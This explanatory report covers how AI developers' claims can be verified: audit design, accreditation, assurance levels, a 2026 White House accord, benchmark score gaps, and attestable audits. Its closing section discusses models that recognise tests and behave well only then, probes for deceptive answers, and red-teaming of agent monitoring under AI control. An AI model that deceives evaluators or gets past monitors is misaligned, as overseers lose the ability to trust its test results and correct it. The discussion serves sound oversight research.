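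They recommend a standard report that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text, while the public could get a summary or a version without sensitive details. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

If the developer objects to a sentence in the audit report, somebody has to decide whether it is sensitive or merely embarrassing. A contract could give the developer 30 days to object and have disagreements settled by a person both sides chose before the audit began. It could also let the auditor publish a few facts without permission, including who did the audit, what it covered, whether the auditor finished, and whether the developer refused any requests for evidence. An auditor who resigned halfway through could then at least disclose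 that.

A public report should also include the conditions under which its conclusions expire. A developer may change its model, software or safeguards soon after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to list its assumptions, so that a conclusion lapses when an assumption behind it no longer holds. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards might lapse when the developer gives the model internet access.

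### Who accredits the verifier

Few buyers can judge whether an AI evaluator is competent. Accreditation, a formal recognition that an organisation meets set standards, gives them a shortcut. It also lets a regulator penalise an evaluator by withdrawing its accreditation. But early rules could favour large firms with experience of accreditation over small technical groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour. The standards could also reduce an audit to a checklist.

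Brundage and colleagues propose different grades of accreditation, with specialist qualifications. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee the auditors. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body might find it easier than a government department to pay specialists and keep its methods current.

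Accreditation will not do much if nobody checks the accredited auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors were certified and could lose their certification, but before the experiment nobody routinely repeated their measurements. Rice and Weber's findings on American auditors suggest that supervision can also fall short. An oversight body for AI should therefore recheck some of the auditors' findings itself and publish how often it gets a different answer.

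### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. An auditor who has read a company's security policy and one who has tried to steal its model might both report that security is adequate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The last column of the table illustrates how an auditor might check a developer's claim that only 40 employees can copy its model weights.

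| Level | Evidence and access | Feasibility in January 2026 | Checking the claim about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice | Review the list of authorised employees that the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Extract the list directly from the access system and interview the staff who run it |
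| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Trace every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud providers |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Establish that no hidden copy exists, even if staff are trying to conceal one |

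An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. An audit of one safeguard may need little beyond its records, while an AAL-2 audit of a whole company needs evidence from many teams. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for frontier AI, but the right level for a decision depends on what could go wrong. A company buying a writing assistant may be satisfied with AAL-1, while a government that fears a developer would lie about a dangerous model needs something closer to AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

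At the two feasible levels, an auditor still has to trust the company to some extent, so these audits are better at catching honest errors and careless exaggeration than determined deception. Readers should therefore gain less confidence from a favourable AAL-1 report than they might expect from the word "audited".

Some of the proposal's many contributors would benefit from more auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a certification company. But their judgment that the two highest levels are not yet feasible is more believable because it limits what their own organisations can sell.

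### The White House accord

The largest test of these choices so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and six companies. President Trump, whose preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter the same month calling for more independent oversight of the most advanced developers.

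According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, who lists Musk's company as xAI, the two-page accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
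- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The board committee is a useful part of the design because the managers responsible for a release may not pass on an auditor's report if only they receive it. Directors are under less pressure to meet the release date, and if they receive the findings directly, they cannot later claim ignorance. But they still work for the company, and its shareholders may want the release as much as its managers do.

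The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reported the meeting. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

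These commitments settle only a few of the choices that determine how much an audit is worth:

| Choice | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each company hires its own auditor | What independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest |
| Payment | Nothing specific | Who pays, and whether the company can end the contract after a bad report |
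| Access | Nothing specific | Which records, models and staff the auditor can see |
| Scope | Whether the controls work | Which controls and models the auditor has to test, and against what standard |
| Publication | The auditor reports to the board committee | Whether the government or the public will see the findings |
| Accreditation | Nothing specific | Who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator |
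| Timing | Hire an auditor by 31 December | When the auditor has to finish |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a narrow review that is never finished. Nothing suggests that any of the six plans to do this, and some may go much further than the accord asks. But outsiders will learn very little from the announcement alone, because a careful company and an evasive one could both truthfully say they had hired an independent auditor.

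The order of the deadlines could also create a conflict of interest. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor that starts in January may be asked for advice on those standards, and would then have to judge controls it helped design. A company can avoid this by getting the advice from another firm.

### Who is criticising the accord

Some of the most detailed criticism has come from firms that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai, who runs Schellman, a provider of accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors'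 work.

An executive of the audit firm A-LIGN similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper ones who cut corners. The Oversight Board's open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), published two days after the signing, also calls for careful design. The board reviews Meta's decisions about online content, so it too has an interest in the spread of independent oversight.

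These interests don't make the criticism wrong. Anyone can check whether a two-page text defines independence, and Gujarat shows that auditors who cut corners can push the price below the cost of honest work. The remedies call for more caution, because rules that favour established accreditation would help firms that already have it and could shut out technical groups with little experience of formal audits. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary, since technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence.

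In a joint audit, a technical group could test the model and its safeguards while an assurance firm checked the records and decisions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors when they lack a skill. The audit report should state who was responsible for each conclusion, because otherwise each auditor may assume that another has checked a doubtful claim.

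### Evaluators' ties and capacity

Many of the people best able to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, or might want to. The NTIA cites an AI company's observation that talent is concentrated in private laboratories, which leaves less for independent evaluation. A former employee may know where to look for problems, but may also own shares in the company or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. Long waiting periods would improve independence but shrink an already small pool of experts.

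Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Even a group that takes no payment from developers has something to lose if it has built its reputation on early tests of new models and a developer stops inviting it. A legal right to access would reduce this dependence. Until evaluators have that right, they can disclose who gave them access, on what terms, and whether the developer has ever withdrawn it.

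It is unclear whether there are enough qualified evaluators. The six signatories had four weeks between the December meeting and the hiring deadline, and all are looking for evaluators at the same time. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor might therefore finish a careful assessment of one model after the developer has moved on to the next.

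These shortages are a reason to start with a limited scope, provided the auditor is open about the limits. An audit that establishes who can copy the model weights, with evidence that a second auditor could check, is more useful than a general opinion that a company manages its risks well. A customer or regulator can tell which kind a signatory has bought by asking for the contract, or at least the parts on scope, access, payment, termination and publication. The company could share those parts without revealing anything about its models.

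## How to test a claim on the AI system itself

Many claims are about how an AI system behaves, and a verifier can often check these by running the system. To find out who can copy a model's weights, a verifier would mainly read records instead. How conclusive a test can be depends on the type of claim.

### Which check fits which claim

| Type of claim | Example | How to check it | What may remain uncertain |
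|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "The assistant gets 97% of dosages right" | Repeat the developer's test, then test the system on the buyer's own cases | Whether future cases will be similar |
| Process | "An outside group tested the model before release" | Compare dated records and interview the people who did the work | Whether the testing was any good |
| Ability | "The model can find security flaws in software" | Have it find some | How reliably it does so |
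| Absence of a danger | "The model has no hidden objectives" | Try hard to make the danger appear, and examine the model's internal workings | Whether the danger exists but did not appear |

A single statement can combine several types of claim. "Safe for medical use" might mean that a hospital's AI assistant summarises records accurately, that doctors reviewed its errors before release, and that nobody can trick it into revealing another patient's data. A verifier should check each part separately.

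Interviewers can best test process claims by asking about a particular event. An engineer asked whether the company tests its models will probably say yes. A missing or superficial process is much harder to hide if the interviewer asks the engineer to open the results of the last test and explain what the team changed because of them.

Performance claims are the easiest to check, but a small difference between two scores can be due to chance. If a developer reports 90% on 200 questions and a buyer measures 85% on 200 similar ones, the 5-point gap is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 6.5 percentage points.

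### Two products that did worse in outside tests

Epic, a US medical records software company, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 on the same measure. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

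Epic objected that the study did not reflect the adjustments hospitals make before using the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

The definition matters because a model can get credit for predicting sepsis that doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), also from Michigan, found that the original model did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Two honest teams could therefore get very different results from the same model by counting different hours of a patient's stay. A hospital needs the figure for the hours when a warning would still help.

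The choice of test material also mattered for Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for an AI-text detector that scored 53% on general text. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, while Workado told customers it had used a wider range of material, including blog posts.

A customer could have discovered the gap between 98% and 53% accuracy by testing the software on 20 ordinary texts of known origin. Software that is 98% accurate would make more than three mistakes less than once in 1,000 such tests, while software that is 53% accurate would make three or fewer only about three times in 1,000.

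### How often companies' scores hold up

Large gaps like these seem to be uncommon for the best-known tests of language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. It found no statistically significant difference for any model. The seven scores published by the developers themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could be due to chance. However, the comparison covers only one test and one model per company, and it could not have detected an exaggeration of two or three points in a single score.

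SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a research fellowship project by Sam Donahue, made a broader comparison and found a larger gap. It covered 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

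The differences probably vary a lot from pair to pair. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a pair that differs by only 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless some pairs differ by much more. Donahue used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks, and an audit of the method identified 27 problems. The study is reasonable evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher, but some of the gap may come from different test settings, so it doesn't show that developers exaggerate by five points.

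A developer can also publish accurate scores and still give too favourable an impression of its model. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's own tests, it was about eight months behind.

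| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished programming tasks) | 44% | 60% |

The model may have seen some of the public questions in training, or PortBench may require skills that DeepSeek had worked on less. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones the model did badly on. But CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, and outsiders cannot repeat a test it has not published.

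CAISI found a similar pattern in July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It reproduced two of the Chinese developer's scores. Z.ai had also rated the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

A buyer can therefore put more trust in a specific score on a well-known test than in a developer's statement about how its model compares with others. Often there is no outside score to consult. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) included a third party's evaluation. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) points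 out that outside checks of the most advanced models also arrive weeks to months after release. Until then, customers have to rely on the developer or run their own tests.

### Why honest tests disagree

In 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. This looks like exaggeration, but Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings. Evaluators have to make many choices that the name of a benchmark does not settle, and a later Epoch AI article measured or collected the effects of several:

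| What the evaluator changes | Example of the effect |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the amount of randomness in the answers | One model's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%, though repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much |
| The software that gives the model tools and lets it act | A difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified |
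| The type of connection used to reach the model | A 23-point difference on a customer service test, according to the developer MiniMax |

The company that hosts an open-weight model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and its experiment counted such errors as wrong answers. Hosts were noticeably worse at running a newer model than an established one, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish results soon after a release.

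Even the software that reads a model's answers can change the score. If it looks for "Answer: B" and the model writes "The correct option is B", it may mark a correct answer wrong. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) proposes counting the answers whose marks depend on how the software reads them, so that users can tell how much the score could change.

To check a disputed score, the verifier should first repeat the test with the developer's exact model version, instructions and tools. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 and found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended instructions lowered the model's scores on mathematics tests by 5% to 10%. If the repeated test gives the same score, the verifier can change one setting at a time to match the buyer's conditions. If it doesn't, the verifier should ask for the original outputs before concluding that the developer made the score up.

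A buyer may get a lower score than the developer even if neither made a mistake. For instance, a hospital that can't use the developer's recommended software may get a lower score with its own software, and it should base its decision on that score.

### Picking the best of many results

A developer that measures many versions of a model and publishes only the best result will overstate the model's quality, even if every measurement is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena let some companies test several versions privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

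To measure how much a company could gain by choosing between scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. A company that could choose the higher score would still have gained four places.

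The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If a company submitted 27 identical models and each score had that margin of error, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, and choosing the better ones is a legitimate part of development. But the winner's published score will still tend to be too high, because the company chose it partly for a score raised by chance. Measuring the winner again with new votes would remove this bias.

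Companies could also train their models on the Arena's questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested it on a benchmark designed to resemble the Arena. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and the Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. But the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for another developer to repeat. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. A buyer can ask a developer how many versions it submitted and whether it sells the version that earned the score.

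### When the test itself is faulty

Repeating a test can confirm a score without showing that the test is valid. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had helped make standard, partly because models had increasingly seen the tasks in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

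Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also contain shortcuts. An agent that is supposed to solve a scientific problem may instead find the paper with the answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared scores with and without shortcuts in five cases. The shortcuts raised the score in all five, by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cases all involved known flaws, so they don't show how common these flaws are.

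A verifier should read a sample of the questions and the model's full answers, including its searches and commands, before relying on a score. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every public ranking should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, any requirements the tests assume but don't state, and a second score based only on the sound tasks.

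### Attestable audits

A developer may refuse to give an auditor its model for fear of theft, while the auditor may refuse to reveal the test in case the developer trains the model on it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside secure hardware that neither side can look into. The hardware keeps its memory encrypted, even from the owner of the computer, and can sign statements about what it has run. An audit would work as follows:

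1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The secure hardware starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and signs a statement identifying that software. The developer and the auditor check the statement before they send anything.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test. Both encrypt their files so that only the secure hardware can read them.
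4. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each file, which would change if anyone altered the file. This commits the developer to one exact model.
5. The hardware runs the test and produces an overall score.
6. It signs a statement that links the two fingerprints to the score and publishes the statement in a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed the model to fit into the available memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared the results with those of the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and of the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI.

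| | Secure hardware | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the secure hardware cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is for the ordinary processor. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on the secure hardware and eight minutes on the graphics chip. This is practical for a short test of a small model but not for a long test of a large one.

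Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times. Model size will remain a problem for longer. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can already run some tests of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full-scale tests of models with more than 400 billion. Compressing a large model to make it fit weakens the evidence, because the compressed version may behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model on the secure hardware scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the uncompressed one.

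The signature proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, provided that the secure hardware works as its manufacturer claims. A developer would find it very hard to invent the score or swap in another model during the audit. But the signature doesn't show whether the test was adequate, so a perfect score on a test with broken tasks would get an equally valid signature. A developer could also submit several versions and advertise the best, as on Chatbot Arena, unless the log shows who submitted each one.

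The signature also doesn't prove that customers are using the model that passed, because the developer could run a different one on its ordinary servers the next day. Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from secure hardware too, which would check the model's fingerprint against the log and sign every answer. The developer would then pay the extra cost for every customer request, not just for the audit.

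### What testing behaviour cannot show

Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not try to escape human control. As Seth and Sankarapu argue, behavioural tests cannot provide that evidence, because a model that behaves well only during tests produces the same test results as one that always behaves well.

This is a practical concern because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, for example by noticing an unrealistic story or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, a model may have learned in training to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

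A clean test record is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous model would be less likely to produce one. If a dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of test scenarios, it would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 independent scenarios without misbehaving. If a safe model always passes, a clean record is then about 150 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, which is strong evidence of safety. But if there is also a 50% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every scenario as a test and behave well throughout, a clean record is only about twice as likely from a safe model, and thousands more scenarios of the same kind would hardly raise that ratio.

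More realistic tests help, as does comparing a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in real use. Results also depend on how testers present a task. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks step by step. Testers who asked only the direct questions would have greatly overestimated the model's safeguards.

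Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A probe is a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal calculations, such as those that accompany deceptive answers. They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine in ten flagged answers would still be honest. The researchers also needed access to the model's internal workings, which outside verifiers rarely get. And a probe that works on known examples of deception may miss a new kind.

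For this reason Seth and Sankarapu would combine probes with two other checks. In one, the verifier changes parts of the model's internal calculations to see which ones produce the safe behaviour. In the other, the verifier compares the model before and after safety training. They acknowledge that all three methods could give false reassurance. They suggest a voluntary trial in which the verifier publishes the result even if it cannot reproduce the developer's findings. If the trial fails, they think governments should ask developers for more modest claims.

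One reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is that regulators rarely need certainty. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft when tests and structured safety arguments show that an accident is acceptably unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the ways they can, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. An aircraft also can't recognise a test and change its behaviour, so test results are a better guide to its performance in service than they are for an AI system.

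A more promising reply is that a developer can make a model safe enough to use without proving that it has no hidden objectives. In this approach, called AI control, the developer assumes that the model has such objectives and shows that its safeguards would still stop it from doing serious harm. A verifier can test the safeguards by having people, or a model instructed to misbehave, try to get past the monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes such a test. Seth and Sankarapu accept that control is useful but reply that it addresses a different question, since legal requirements often concern the model itself.

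For many decisions, though, the question about safeguards is more useful. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments mainly needs to know whether a harmful payment would go through. The developer could replace the claim "the model has no hidden objectives" with "our monitoring blocked 490 of 500 attempted unauthorised payments", and a verifier could repeat that test. The result would hold only while the monitoring stayed in place and real attempts were no cleverer than those in the test. The second condition becomes harder to meet as models become more capable, so the developer would need to repeat the test with each new model.
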